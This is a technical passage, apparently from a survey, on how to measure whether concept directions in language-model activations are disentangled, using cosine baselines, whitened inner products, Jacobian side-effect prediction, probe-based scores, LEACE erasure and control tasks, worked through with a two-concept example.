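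Shafran and Geva also directly tested the gap between reading and steering. They restricted each probe to the 128 directions with the largest average effect on the output for the concept's texts. Median classification accuracy fell only from 93.8% to 90.4%, while the median steering score rose by between 17% and 118%, depending on the model. Ordinary probes evidently put much of their weight on parts of the activation that help detect a concept but have little influence on the model's output. The restricted probes often steered about as well as the difference of means, which needs no such restriction.

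## Angles between concept directions

The quickest check of linear disentanglement is the cosine between two concept directions $v_i$ and $v_j$:

$$\cos(v_i, v_j) = \frac{v_i \cdot v_j}{\|v_i\|\,\|v_j\|}.$$

If the concept directions $v_i$ and $v_j$ both have length 1, the cosine of the angle between them equals the increase in the reading along $v_j$ when someone adds $v_i$ to an activation. Computing the cosine requires no new texts or steering. But random vectors in a high-dimensional space also usually have cosines near 0, and the cosine depends on the choice of coordinates, which someone could change without changing what the model does.

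### Summaries and the chance baseline

With $n$ concepts there are $n(n-1)/2$ cosines to summarise. The score from *Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement* averages their absolute values, so that positive and negative overlaps can't cancel:

$$O_i = 1 - \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{j \neq i} |\cos(v_i, v_j)|.$$

An average can hide one large overlap. The warmth direction in *From Stories to Features* has a cosine of 0.943 with the empathy direction. If it were at right angles to the other 1,034 concept directions, its orthogonality would be 0.999. The maximum cosine would reveal this overlap, but it doesn't capture the combined effect of many small ones. The earlier concept with fifty overlaps of 0.1 has a maximum of only 0.1, although together these overlaps turn its reading direction by 45 degrees.

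A third summary, $R_i^2$, detects both cases. It is the share of $v_i$'s squared length that lies in the space spanned by all the other directions. It is at least 0.89 for warmth and 0.5 for the concept with fifty small overlaps. The reading direction that cancels the others has a cosine of $\sqrt{1 - R_i^2}$ with $v_i$. The drawback is that $R_i^2$ grows with the number of concepts. For random directions it averages $(n-1)/d$, which is 0.25 for 1,036 concepts in 4,096 dimensions.

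The other summaries also need a chance baseline. The cosine between two random vectors of length 1 is their dot product, a sum of $d$ terms. Each term is about $1/d$ in size and has a random sign, so the terms mostly cancel, and the cosine has a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{d}$, which is 0.016 at $d = 4{,}096$. The average absolute cosine is about 0.012, so meaningless random directions have an orthogonality of about 0.988. The largest absolute cosine grows with the number of pairs. It is typically about 0.05 among 27 random directions and about 0.08 among 1,036.

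Real activations have a higher floor because they don't use all dimensions equally. Acharya, Rimal and Dhakal (2026), in *Concepts Whisper While Syntax Shouts*, summarise earlier findings that activations cluster in a narrow cone, and that a few outlier dimensions, often linked to how frequent a token is, have far more variance than the rest. If directions vary with variances $\lambda_1, \dots, \lambda_d$ along different axes, their cosines behave roughly as if the space had only

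$$d_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i \lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum_i \lambda_i^2}$$

dimensions. Suppose ten of 4,096 coordinates have 100 times the variance of the others. Then $d_{\text{eff}}$ is about 250, and the standard deviation of the cosine rises from 0.016 to 0.063.

Using the same comparison texts for two directions can raise the cosine expected between unrelated concepts much further. Suppose a researcher computes an "angry" direction and a "medical" direction by subtracting the mean activation of the same neutral texts from each group's mean. Because both directions include the same subtracted mean, they have a cosine of 0.5 if the three means are at right angles and equally long, even though anger and medicine are unrelated. The researcher can get a better baseline than $1/\sqrt{d}$ by randomly reassigning the texts to the groups, recomputing the directions in the same way, and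 repeating this many times.

### Political-opinion vectors

Hu, Yang and colleagues (2025) use the cosine in a typical way in *Fine-Grained Interpretation of Political Opinions in Large Language Models*. They worried that a single left–right direction mixes different disagreements, since a party can be nationalist and still favour redistribution. So they split politics into four dimensions: equality versus market, globe versus nation, liberty versus authority, and progress versus tradition. GPT-4o wrote a left-leaning and a right-leaning statement about each of 970 news headlines, and the researchers computed directions in eight models using differences of means, PCA of pair differences and logistic probes.

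They count the vectors as disentangled if the correlations are strong within a dimension and weak across dimensions. The first half of this criterion is hard to fail because, by default, they use the negative of the left-leaning vector for the right-leaning concept, and a vector and its negative have a cosine of $-1$ whatever the data.

In Llama3-8B, the PCA directions for economic equality and civil authority, which belong to different dimensions, had a cosine of 0.85 at layer 8 and $-0.17$ at layer 28. Hu and colleagues conclude that early layers conflate a left-leaning concept with a right-leaning one and that later layers separate them.

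The change in the cosine may have another explanation. If the PCA direction barely predicts political leaning at layer 8, there is little basis for choosing its sign, which PCA leaves arbitrary. The cosine's magnitude means that the pair differences in both datasets vary most along nearly the same axis, but that axis could be unrelated to politics, such as sentence length. By layer 28, political content may have become the largest source of variation. If so, the cosine changed because PCA picked out different properties at the two layers, and the model might never have represented equality and authority as the same concept.

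The later value also differs from zero. It is 11 standard deviations below zero by the $1/\sqrt{d}$ baseline, although a baseline computed from the actual activations would probably make it less extreme. A modest negative cosine also makes sense, because in the texts a model learns from, people who argue for equality tend to argue against authority. The probes' results on statements unlike the training data are stronger evidence for the four-way split. The separate probes stayed accurate on these statements, while a probe for a single left–right axis got worse.

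### The same concepts in stretched coordinates

In the earlier two-concept example, sentiment lies along $u = (1, 0)$ and formality along $v = (0.6, 0.8)$. Suppose we multiply the second coordinate of every activation by 10 and divide the next layer's weights on that coordinate by 10. The two changes cancel, so the model's output stays the same. But $v$ becomes $(0.6, 8)$, and its cosine with $u$ drops from 0.6 to about 0.07.

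Multiplying the second coordinate by 10 leaves the two concepts as separate as before. The clean reading direction for sentiment changes from $(1, -0.75)$ to $(1, -0.075)$ but gives the same readings, and adding $u$ still changes sentiment without changing formality. Dividing the second coordinate by 10 instead would raise the cosine to 0.99, also without changing how separate the concepts are.

A change of coordinates $M$ turns an activation $h$ into $Mh$ and a steering vector $\delta$ into $M\delta$. A reading direction $w$ must become $M^{-\top}w$ to keep its readings the same. The dot product $w \cdot \delta$ therefore never changes, but the cosine between two steering vectors, or between two reading directions, can take almost any value depending on $M$.

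Park and colleagues argue that a language model's training objective does not favor one set of coordinates over another at the model's last step. The model has an unembedding vector $\gamma(y)$ for each word $y$, and the word's probability is proportional to $\exp(\lambda \cdot \gamma(y))$, where $\lambda$ is the final activation. For any invertible matrix $A$, replacing every $\gamma$ with $A\gamma$ and every $\lambda$ with $A^{-\top}\lambda$ leaves all the probabilities the same, and the training objective depends only on those probabilities.

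A model's architecture restricts which changes of coordinates its layers can undo. Murphy and Brostow (2026), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space*, note that most current models normalise an activation before each layer processes it. A common method, RMSNorm, rescales every activation to the same length. They prove that a linear layer after this step can undo a change of coordinates only if the change is a rotation or reflection, possibly with uniform scaling.

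The tenfold stretch shows why. After stretching and normalising, the directions $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$ are unchanged, so a matrix that undoes the stretch would have to keep both fixed, and only the identity does that. But the diagonal direction $(0.71, 0.71)$ has become about $(0.10, 0.995)$, which the identity can't restore. The stretch would therefore change the output of a real transformer with RMSNorm, so the angles in its residual stream aren't arbitrary in the way the simple argument suggests.

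After the normalisation, the model multiplies each coordinate by a learned gain. Doubling one gain and halving the matching column of the unembedding matrix leaves the output unchanged but changes the angles between the unembedding vectors. Murphy and Brostow remove this ambiguity by multiplying the gains into the unembedding vectors before computing the angles. A high-variance coordinate can still dominate the resulting angles, so the fact that they are well defined doesn't show that the ordinary cosine measures disentanglement.

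### The causal inner product

If the ordinary dot product isn't the right way to compare concepts, a researcher needs some principle for choosing a better one. Park and colleagues start from the meaning of the concepts. Causally separable concepts, such as language and gender, should have orthogonal directions. They call any inner product

$$\langle x, y \rangle_C = x^\top M y$$

a causal inner product if it is zero for every pair of causally separable concepts.

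Their theory gives each concept $W$ two directions. The unembedding direction $\bar\gamma_W$ is the common direction of word differences such as "queen" minus "king". It works as a reading direction, because $\lambda \cdot \bar\gamma_W$ determines the odds of "queen" against "king". The embedding direction $\bar\lambda_W$ is the change in the final activation that changes $W$ and no separable concept, so it works as a steering vector. The two satisfy

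$$\bar\lambda_W \cdot \bar\gamma_W > 0, \qquad \bar\lambda_W \cdot \bar\gamma_Z = 0$$

for every concept $Z$ that is causally separable from $W$. The reading and writing directions in the two-concept example have the same relation.

By the unification theorem, a causal inner product converts one kind of direction into the other, so $\bar\lambda_W$ points along $M\bar\gamma_W$. By definition, $M\bar\gamma_W$ has a dot product of zero with $\bar\gamma_Z$ for every separable $Z$ and a positive dot product with $\bar\gamma_W$. If there are enough separable concepts to span the whole space together with $W$, only one direction has these properties, so it must be $\bar\lambda_W$. This condition is demanding because a space with 4,096 dimensions requires 4,095 concepts that are each causally separable from $W$.

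Finding $M$ takes one more assumption. If someone picks a word at random from the vocabulary, learning that it's French should reveal little about whether it is male or female. Park and colleagues assume that such values are uncorrelated across the vocabulary for every pair of separable concepts. This narrows $M$ down to a family with $d$ free parameters, and with no principle for choosing among them, they take the simplest member:

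$$M = \mathrm{Cov}(\gamma)^{-1}.$$

The inner product is then the ordinary dot product after whitening the unembedding vectors. This method resembles Haufe and colleagues' conversion of filters into patterns, but it uses the inverse covariance of the unembedding vectors instead of the covariance of the activations. The two methods agree for every concept only if one covariance is proportional to the inverse of the other.

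The main test used LLaMA-2-7B and 27 concepts, including verb forms, plurals, gender, capitalisation and four pairs of languages. Each direction was the average difference between the words in 4 to 63 pairs. For 26 of the concepts, the differences for individual pairs matched the direction computed from the other pairs clearly better than differences between random words did. The exception was the relation of a thing to its part, such as "bus" to "seats".

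After whitening, most pairs of concepts were nearly orthogonal, but the verb concepts overlapped with one another, as did the language pairs. Capitalisation overlapped with most of the language pairs, which is plausible because German capitalises its nouns. The ordinary cosine gave similar results in LLaMA-2, with some odd exceptions, such as linking word frequency to many unrelated concepts. In Gemma-2B, only the whitened cosine showed a sensible pattern.

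To test the unification theorem, the researchers multiplied the gender direction by $\mathrm{Cov}(\gamma)^{-1}$ and added the result to the final activation for prompts such as "Long live the". This made "queen" more likely relative to "king" but barely changed the likelihood of "King" relative to "king". The method needs concepts with single-token word pairs, which rules out truthfulness and even the word "princess", because LLaMA-2 splits it into two tokens. It also covers only the final activation, while most steering happens in earlier layers.

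### What whitening does to two concepts

The two-concept example shows what a whitened cosine measures. Put $u$ and $v$ into the columns of a matrix $G$, and let $\rho$ be the correlation between the sentiment and formality labels. The covariance of the activations is

$$\Sigma = G R G^\top, \qquad R = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & \rho \\ \rho & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

If the labels are independent, $R$ is the identity and $u^\top \Sigma^{-1} v = 0$, so whitening makes $u$ and $v$ orthogonal whatever their original angle.

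With correlated labels, the differences of means are $\Delta_a = 2(u + \rho v)$ for sentiment and $\Delta_b = 2(v + \rho u)$ for formality. These are the two columns of $2GR$, so

$$\Delta_a^\top \Sigma^{-1} \Delta_b = 4\,\big(R\,G^\top G^{-\top} R^{-1} G^{-1} G\,R\big)_{12} = 4R_{12} = 4\rho.$$

Both differences have a squared length of 4 after whitening, so their whitened cosine is $\rho$. Here are the values for the example. The last row uses the clean reading directions for sentiment, $(1, -0.75)$, and formality, $(0, 1.25)$.

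| Directions compared | Label correlation | Ordinary cosine | Whitened cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| $u$ and $v$ | 0 | 0.60 | 0 |
| $u$ and $v$ | 0.5 | 0.60 | $-0.50$ |
| Differences of means | 0.5 | 0.95 | 0.50 |
| Clean reading directions | any | $-0.60$ | not applicable |

The whitened cosine of the two differences of means therefore depends only on the labels in the sample. It is 0.5 whatever the angle between the model's directions for sentiment and formality. The second row shows that if a researcher knew the correct writing directions, whitening them with the correlated sample would give a cosine of $-0.5$, which looks like a conflict between the concepts.

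The same holds when noise makes the labels hard to read. The whitened cosine of two differences of means then equals the correlation between the best linear predictions of the two labels. That correlation may be useful, but anyone studying how the model arranges its concepts has to balance the data first. Park and colleagues avoid part of the problem by counting each word in the vocabulary once, and they acknowledge that separable concepts may well be correlated in natural text.

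### Does whitening make everything orthogonal?

Critics of the causal inner product argue that it produces orthogonality whether or not the concepts mean anything. It whitens the word vectors, which spreads them out as evenly as possible. If a vocabulary had no more words than the space has dimensions, any two centred word vectors would be almost exactly orthogonal after whitening, whatever the words were. Real vocabularies are much larger, but vectors in a space with thousands of dimensions tend to be nearly orthogonal anyway.

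The critics tested this on later work by Park's group, which used whitening to study hierarchies in Gemma-2B. One of its claims was that the vector for "animal" is orthogonal to the step from "animal" to "mammal". The critics ran the same code on emotions and on five nonsense categories, each containing about a hundred unrelated objects. The nonsense categories showed much the same orthogonality as the animals, and the animals still showed it when the critics replaced the trained unembedding vectors with random ones. They also reported that joy and sadness were orthogonal, although one would expect opposites to point in opposite directions.

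One of the original researchers replied that the critics' plot hadn't estimated a vector for joy. Once both were estimated, the vectors for joy and sadness had a cosine of 0.22, about ten times the standard deviation of the cosine between random directions in Gemma's 2,048 dimensions. The group also argued that the two vectors needn't be opposites, since some contexts make both words more likely.

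The reply partly confirms the main objection. When the original researchers shuffled the unembedding vectors among the words, the vector for "animal" was still orthogonal to the vector from "animal" to "mammal". To see why, suppose all the whitened word vectors have length 1 and are orthogonal, and let $p$ be the average over all $N$ animal words and $c$ the average over the mammals among them. Then $p \cdot c = 1/N$ and $p \cdot p = 1/N$, so $p \cdot (c - p) = 0$. Any list of words that contains another will therefore pass the test. But when the researchers estimated the two vectors from separate sets of words, the orthogonality disappeared for the shuffled vectors and remained for the real ones. So the hierarchy result seems to reflect something in the model, although the original test couldn't have shown it.

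The near-zero values among the 27 LLaMA-2 concepts are weak evidence for the same reason. The overlaps between related concepts look more convincing, but shared words could produce some of them. For example, "adding" minus "add" and "added" minus "add" both subtract the vector for "add". If the three word vectors are orthogonal and equally long, the two differences have a cosine of 0.5. English–French and French–German also share French words. A baseline that keeps the word lists but shuffles the vectors among the words would show how much of the pattern comes from shared words alone.

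Another kind of control keeps the amount of whitening and randomises its directions. To carry a concept direction from one language to another, Acharya and colleagues whitened it with the first language's covariance, rotated it, and reversed the whitening with the second language's covariance. They compared the result with the concept's direction in the second language, across 17 models and four language pairs. The method beat a plain rotation in 50.3% of cases. A fake covariance with the same variances along random axes beat the plain rotation in 51.0%, and the difference between the two rates was not significant ($p = 0.95$).

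Whitening didn't help with this task, whichever axes it used. That is weaker evidence about whether separable concepts are orthogonal, because a method can fail to translate concepts between languages and still separate language from gender.

Acharya and colleagues also found a problem with using the causal inner product on activations. They ordered the axes of the unembedding covariance from largest variance to smallest, then measured what share of the total variance was covered by the axes needed to reach half of a vector's squared length. The share was 76% on average for random vectors and 93% for differences between mean activations. These concept directions therefore lie mostly along axes where the unembedding vectors vary little, which whitening magnifies. Differences between unembedding vectors had the opposite tendency. In the most extreme model they list, the largest variance was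 284,000 times the smallest, so without regularisation a minor component of an activation direction could dominate its cosine with another direction after whitening.

### Angles that predict side effects

A different approach is to choose vectors whose angles have a direct meaning for the model's output. Murphy and Brostow use the Jacobian $J_\ell$, a matrix that describes how a small push at layer $\ell$ changes the final activation. They average it over many texts and positions, and define a vector for each word $t$:

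$$v_t = J_\ell^\top u_t,$$

where $u_t$ is the word's unembedding vector with the gains multiplied in. For a small push of fixed length, $v_t$ is the direction that raises the score of word $t$ the most on average. This is similar to Shafran and Geva's gradient for a list of words, but with one direction for all contexts.

Now push the activations along the vector for another word, $s$. To a first approximation, the score of word $t$ changes by

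$$\Delta z_t \approx k\, v_t \cdot \frac{v_s}{\|v_s\|} = k\,\|v_t\| \cos(v_s, v_t),$$

where $k$ depends on the strength of the push. So the cosine predicts a side effect. A push towards "dog" should also raise "puppy", and by more than it raises "carburettor".

Murphy and Brostow tested this in 19 language models with between 410 million and 14 billion parameters. They pushed each model towards each of 300 words at a middle layer, using pushes about as long as the activations, and recorded the effect on 1,500 candidate words. After they removed the average effect of each push and the average change of each word, the predicted and measured side effects had a mean rank correlation of 0.70. With shuffled words, the correlation was between 0.01 and 0.04. That's a good result for a first-order approximation, since the pushes were large.

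These vectors are gradients, so the angle between two of them doesn't show that the model is unable to change the two concepts separately. Suppose the later layers in the two-concept example use the clean reading directions for sentiment and formality. Those directions are then the gradients, and their cosine of $-0.6$ correctly predicts that adding the sentiment direction makes a text more casual. Adding $u$ instead avoids this side effect.

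For an arbitrary steering vector $\delta$, the dot product $v_t \cdot \delta$ is more useful because it combines a gradient with the vector that someone will add. It doesn't depend on the choice of coordinates, and in the example it is zero for the effect of $u$ on formality. A researcher could compute it for many unwanted concepts before running any steering test. However, averaging over texts hides side effects that occur only in some contexts, and the study covers only single-token words. Predicting a steering vector's effect on honesty would require a differentiable measure of honesty in the output.

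### Forcing directions to be orthogonal

Instead of measuring angles, one can choose them. *Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement* does this for image models, where attributes such as "beard" and "necktie" often occur together and so get similar directions. It starts from a pattern-type direction for each concept, which is close to a difference of means, and adds a penalty to the training objective:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{concepts}} + \alpha\,\|CC^\top - I\|_F^2.$$

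The rows of $C$ are the concept directions, so the entries of $CC^\top$ are their cosines. The penalty is the sum of squared differences between these entries and those of the identity matrix. The first term keeps each direction aligned with its concept. A variant gives extra weight to pairs that the researcher particularly wants to separate.

On celebrity photos with 40 labelled attributes, the directions became almost orthogonal within 300 rounds of training, and their average AUC fell only slightly. With a small penalty, the average AUC rose a little. The direction for "pale skin" got better at separating images, while the one for "young" got worse. With a very large penalty, AUC dropped sharply. The paper warns that in this limit the method would most likely return random orthogonal directions unrelated to the concepts.

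The two-concept example shows when this might help. Suppose the method rotates the two directions apart by equal amounts until they're orthogonal. The sentiment direction becomes about $(0.95, -0.32)$ whether the method starts from $u$ and $v$ or from the two contaminated differences of means, because both pairs are symmetric around the same line.

| Sentiment direction | Reading | Change in formality when adding it raises sentiment by 1 |
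|---|---|---|
| $u$, independent labels | $a + 0.60b$ | 0 |
| Difference of means, label correlation 0.5 | $a + 0.85b$ | $+0.50$ |
| Either one, after orthogonalisation | $a + 0.33b$ | $-0.33$ |

The reading improves in both cases. Steering improves if the overlap came from correlated labels, but gets worse if the direction was already correct. The final cosine is 0 either way, so a researcher can't use it to tell which happened.

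The paper mostly tests the method in cases where it should help. In one experiment, the researchers added a timestamp to 40% of the photos of blond people and to 0.5% of the others, and made a white box appear more often in photos with the timestamp. Removing the ordinary timestamp direction from the model's activations greatly reduced accuracy on clean photos. Removing the orthogonalised direction made the model rely less on timestamps and reduced accuracy on clean photos much less. This is evidence of better isolation, because the training objective didn't include accuracy on either test set. But the researchers created the overlap between the directions by correlating the labels, and a language model might represent two concepts at a narrow angle for other reasons.

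If the cosines have been optimised, a high orthogonality score shows only that the optimisation worked. Forty directions can easily be made orthogonal in a space with thousands of dimensions, and random vectors already score 0.988 in 4,096 dimensions. The score is also less informative after whitening, which pushes directions towards orthogonality by construction, or when the researcher chooses the layer with the lowest cosines. AUC is a useful second measure, but less so if the researcher uses it to choose $\alpha$ or to decide when to stop training.

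A fairer test would leave one attribute out of the penalty. A researcher could orthogonalise the directions for the other 39 and then check, on photos with balanced labels, whether readings along the "necktie" direction depend less on the omitted attribute than before. If they don't, the method has separated only the directions it was given, and the "necktie" direction may still carry concepts that nobody labelled.

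## Testing isolation by decoding and erasing

Classifiers can test what information a direction carries, which the cosine between two directions doesn't show. A researcher splits each activation into a part inside the concept's subspace and a part outside it, and trains classifiers on both. A sentiment direction passes if the inside part contains sentiment and nothing else, and the outside part contains everything except sentiment.

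### Four scores from one split

A projection $P$ splits an activation $h$ into $Ph$, the part inside the subspace, and $(I-P)h$, the part outside it. Naowarat and colleagues train separate linear classifiers on each part to predict the concept and another concept, and compute four scores.

| Score | The classifier predicts | Measured as | Best possible value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retention | the concept, from inside | accuracy | accuracy on the whole activation |
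| Leakage | the concept, from outside | accuracy | accuracy of always guessing the most common label |
| Purity | the other concept, from inside | error rate | error of always guessing the most common label |
| Interference | the other concept, from outside | error rate | error on the whole activation |

Retention and leakage together measure containment, and purity and interference measure disentanglement. Purity is an error rate, so its best value for a concept with two equally common labels is 50%, where the classifier can only guess.

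In the two-concept example, $h = a\,u + b\,v$ with independent sentiment $a$ and formality $b$, the reading along $u$ is $a + 0.6b$. A threshold at 0 classifies sentiment correctly every time. A threshold at $-1$ classifies formality correctly for three of the four combinations, because only casual complaints have a reading below $-1$. Purity is therefore 25%. The part of $h$ outside the line along $u$ is $(0,\ 0.8b)$, from which a classifier can read formality perfectly and sentiment not at all.

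The line along the clean reading direction $w = (1, -0.75)$ has the opposite problem. Its inside part depends only on $a$, so purity is 50%. But its outside part is $(0.6a + b)\,v$, and the best threshold on it predicts sentiment with 75% accuracy.

| Projection | Retention | Leakage | Purity | Interference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Onto the line along $u$ | 100% | 50% | 25% | 0% |
| Onto the line along $w$ | 100% | 75% | 50% | 0% |
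| Read along $w$, remove along $u$ | 100% | 50% | 50% | 0% |

Each direction passes the test that the other fails, so these tests also require separate directions for reading and removing. The projection in the last row uses both directions and gets the best possible value on all four scores. It measures sentiment along $w$ and subtracts that amount of $u$. Since $Ph = (w \cdot h)\,u = a\,u$, this leaves $b\,v$. More generally, if a projection reads along $w$ and removes along $r$, retention and purity depend only on $w$, while leakage and interference depend only on $r$.

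The classifier also matters. An ordinary logistic probe would miss the 75% in both rows because the data are symmetric, which puts its threshold at zero. At that threshold, it predicts formality from $a + 0.6b with only 50% accuracy, although the AUC, which doesn't depend on the threshold, is 0.75. A researcher who reports only the probe's accuracy could therefore conclude that the $u$ line is pure.

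### Two methods of linear erasure

Iterative nullspace projection trains a linear classifier for the concept, projects out the classifier's weight vector, and repeats this on what remains until a new classifier does no better than chance. In the example, the first round removes $w$ and leaves $(0.6a + b)\,v$. If the researcher notices the remaining sentiment and runs a second round, it removes $v$, the only direction left, and all of formality with it. Sentiment took two rounds to remove here, although removing $u$ alone would have been enough, so the number of rounds is a poor estimate of how many directions a concept occupies.

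LEACE, a later method, computes the projection in one step:

$$P = W^{-1} U U^\top W.$$

Here $W$ is the matrix that whitens the activations, and the columns of $U$ span the covariance between the whitened activations and the labels. For a concept with two values, this simplifies to

$$Ph = \frac{w \cdot h}{w \cdot \Delta\mu}\,\Delta\mu, \qquad w = \Sigma^{-1}\Delta\mu.$$

LEACE therefore measures an activation along the LDA direction and subtracts a multiple of the difference of means. This is the projection in the last row of the table.

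LEACE gives both groups the same mean activation in the data used to fit it. A logistic probe trained on those data then does best by ignoring the activation, so it predicts the concept no better than guessing. This makes LEACE a good tool for measuring isolation, because a researcher can erase one concept and check which others become harder to decode. But the guarantee doesn't extend to new data or nonlinear classifiers.

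### Gender, profession, speech sounds and speakers

Naowarat and colleagues tested these methods on BERT, an older language model that turns text into vectors but doesn't generate text, using short biographies labelled with two genders and 28 professions. They used one set of biographies to estimate the subspaces, a second to train the classifiers and a third to test them. The table shows scores in percent. The covariance method decodes and erases along the covariance between activations and labels, which for gender is the difference between the two groups' mean activations.

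| Subspace and method | Retention | Purity | Leakage | Interference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender, random | 60.3 | 70.0 | 99.1 | 25.3 |
| Gender, LDA | 99.3 | 70.0 | 99.0 | 25.3 |
| Gender, covariance | 99.1 | 70.0 | 58.6 | 26.5 |
| Gender, LEACE | 99.3 | 70.0 | 58.6 | 26.5 |
| Gender, best possible | 99.1 | 70.0 | 53.5 | 25.3 |
| Profession, random | 53.4 | 4.6 | 74.3 | 0.9 |
| Profession, LDA | 76.0 | 26.6 | 63.0 | 0.8 |
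| Profession, covariance | 72.0 | 0.8 | 30.0 | 15.2 |
| Profession, LEACE | 76.0 | 26.6 | 30.0 | 15.1 |
| Profession, best possible | 74.7 | 46.5 | 30.0 | 0.9 |

As its formula implies, LEACE has the same retention and purity as LDA because it reads the concept the same way, and almost the same leakage and interference as the covariance method because it removes the same directions.

For gender, containment is the only property that distinguishes the methods. All of them reach the best purity, and LDA also reaches the best interference, but so does a random direction. A single number carries too little information to identify one of 28 professions, and removing one dimension out of 768 removes little information about profession. Good disentanglement scores for a single direction are therefore weak evidence of isolation when the other concept has many values.

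A 28-dimensional subspace has the opposite problem, since a classifier read gender with 95.4% accuracy even from random profession subspaces. LEACE's purity of 26.6% is well below the best possible 46.5% but much better than the 4.6% for random subspaces. The scores are also asymmetric, since only the gender subspace looks disentangled from the other concept.

Removing the direction of an ordinary logistic probe left gender readable with 98.7% accuracy. Naowarat and colleagues take this as evidence that BERT represents gender redundantly, so that several subspaces can each retain it. They may well be right, but gender remaining readable doesn't prove it. In the two-concept example, sentiment is still readable after $w$ is removed, even though the activation contains only one copy of it, because $w$ and $u$ point in different directions.

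After LEACE, gender could still be predicted with 58.6% accuracy, compared with 53.5% from guessing. In a BERT model fine-tuned to predict professions, the accuracy was 68.5%. The gap from guessing was larger in HuBERT, a model of speech. Naowarat and colleagues studied 39 speech sounds (phones) and the identities of 40 speakers, and tested the subspaces on 40 other speakers. For phones, LEACE's retention was 82.6% out of a possible 87.8%, and its leakage was 29.6%, compared with 7.8% from guessing. For speakers, retention was 48.9% out of a possible 79.9%, and leakage was 54.4%, compared with 2.7% from guessing.

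These percentages are easier to compare when rescaled so that 0 is the accuracy of guessing and 1 is the accuracy on the whole activation. Leakage is then 0.11 for gender, 0.27 for phones and 0.67 for speakers, so the speaker subspace missed most of what distinguishes new speakers. The comparison is imperfect because a task with two labels and one with 40 still differ in difficulty.

### When the concepts depend on each other

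Erasing one concept from an activation without damaging the other information is only possible if that information doesn't reveal the concept. Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026) make this assumption explicit in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*. They write an activation as $X = f(U, C)$, where $C$ is the concept to erase and $U$ is everything else, and assume that $U$ and $C$ are independent. LEACE can still make the group means equal when $U$ and $C$ are dependent, but it can't then preserve all of $U$.

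The two-concept example shows what happens. If sentiment and formality have a correlation of $\rho$, LEACE removes $a(u + \rho v)$ and leaves

$$(I-P)h = (b - \rho a)\,v.$$

Erasing sentiment removes the part of formality that sentiment predicts. A linear prediction of formality, $b$, from the remainder explains $1 - \rho^2$ of the variance of $b$, which is 94% for $\rho = 0.25$, 75% for $\rho = 0.5$ and zero for $\rho = 1$. Measuring interference by accuracy doesn't show this loss. At $\rho = 0.5$, the remainder still has the same sign as $b$, so a noiseless classifier always gets formality right.

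The same remainder can also reveal the erased concept. At $\rho = 0.5$, it is $0.5$ or $-0.5$ when sentiment and formality agree, and $1.5$ or $-1.5$ when they don't. A logistic probe for sentiment gets 50%, a well-placed threshold gets 75%, and a nonlinear classifier gets 100%, because each of the four values corresponds to only one combination of the two concepts. The LEACE guarantee holds here, but it covers only the logistic probe.

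Simai and colleagues therefore erase concepts with a nonlinear method. An encoder turns an activation into a code, and a decoder rebuilds the activation from the code and the concept's label. The training objective penalises any statistical dependence between the code and the label, so the code should keep everything except the concept. On BERT's activations for biographies, this lowered the accuracy of a classifier with five hidden layers to about 56% on gender, while profession accuracy stayed at about 74%. They trained each leakage classifier three times and reported the highest accuracy, a sensible precaution because a badly trained classifier makes erasure look better. They also chose the random seed with the best trade-off out of five, so the result is probably slightly better than a typical run.

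To see how much the independence assumption matters, they ran a simulation in which they could break it by degrees. $U$ had three independent, normally distributed coordinates. They computed

$$s = \alpha U_0 + \sqrt{1 - \alpha^2}\,\varepsilon,$$

where $U_0$ is the first coordinate and $\varepsilon$ is independent noise, and set the concept to the quarter of the distribution in which $s$ fell. At $\alpha = 0$ the concept is independent of $U$, and at $\alpha = 1$ it follows from $U_0$ completely. A fixed random function turned $U$ and $C$ into activations with 16 dimensions, and a new model was trained for each of nine values of $\alpha$.

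At every value of $\alpha$, a nonlinear classifier recovered the concept from the code with hardly more than the 25% accuracy expected by chance. $U_0$ gradually became harder to predict, though most of the information about it survived up to $\alpha = 0.5$. The other two coordinates remained almost perfectly readable. These results are encouraging, but they come from testing the nonlinear method on artificial data with one affected coordinate, so they can't show how LEACE or iterative nullspace projection would behave in a language model. The linear example does suggest a similarly gradual loss for LEACE.

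The simulation also shows how a classifier can miss damage. Simai and colleagues used the decoder to change an activation's concept and compared the result with the correct activation, which they knew because they had made the data. The squared error grew from 0.011 at $\alpha = 0$ to 0.206 at $\alpha = 1$, still far below the error of about 1.5 when the activation was left unchanged. But a classifier classified every change as successful at every value of $\alpha$.

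Concepts in real text are rarely independent. Simai and colleagues divided a set of prompts for testing toxicity into 20 topics and could predict toxicity from the topic alone with 71.4% accuracy, compared with 50% by chance. A method that lowers the accuracy of predicting toxicity below 71.4% must therefore also remove some information about topics. A researcher could count this as a failure of isolation, although no method could avoid it in that dataset. Purity has a similar limit. If profession predicts gender in a sample of biographies, a subspace that fully retains profession can't be perfectly pure with respect to gender.

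### Control tasks

A classifier can also score well by memorising which words go with which label. Control tasks measure how much it could achieve that way. The researcher gives every word a random label that stays the same wherever the word occurs, so "wonderful" might always be 0 and "soup" always 1, and trains the same kind of probe on these labels. The difference between the two accuracies is the probe's selectivity:

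$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy}_{\text{concept}} - \text{accuracy}_{\text{control}}.$$

A probe with 97% accuracy on the concept and 93% on the control task has a selectivity of 4 points. A probe with 90% and 55% has a selectivity of 35 points, so it gives better evidence that the activations represent the concept, despite its lower accuracy on the concept.

A probe that has memorized labels for individual words can still do well on new texts, because they contain many of the same words. A linear classifier in $d$ dimensions can give any combination of labels to $d + 1$ points in general position. If each of 1,000 words had a stable activation in a space with 4,096 dimensions, a linear probe could learn random labels for all of them and apply them perfectly to the same words in new sentences. A toxicity probe could likewise succeed by learning a long list of insults. Testing it on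 words that didn't occur in the training data would help to rule this out.

To test retention, the control has to estimate a new direction from the random labels and measure that direction's retention on new texts. A classifier inside a single line can choose little more than a threshold, so it can't memorise a vocabulary. The memorising happens earlier, when the researcher estimates the direction. After the direction is removed, a classifier can still use nearly all the dimensions of the activation. Some of the leakage after removing a gender probe could therefore come from relearning individual words such as "she", and a control task on the remaining dimensions would show how easily the classifier can do that.

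High selectivity isn't evidence of isolation. If sentiment and formality are strongly correlated in the training texts, a probe that detects formality rather than sentiment will still predict the sentiment labels far more accurately than random ones.

### DCI, mutual information gap and mean correlation

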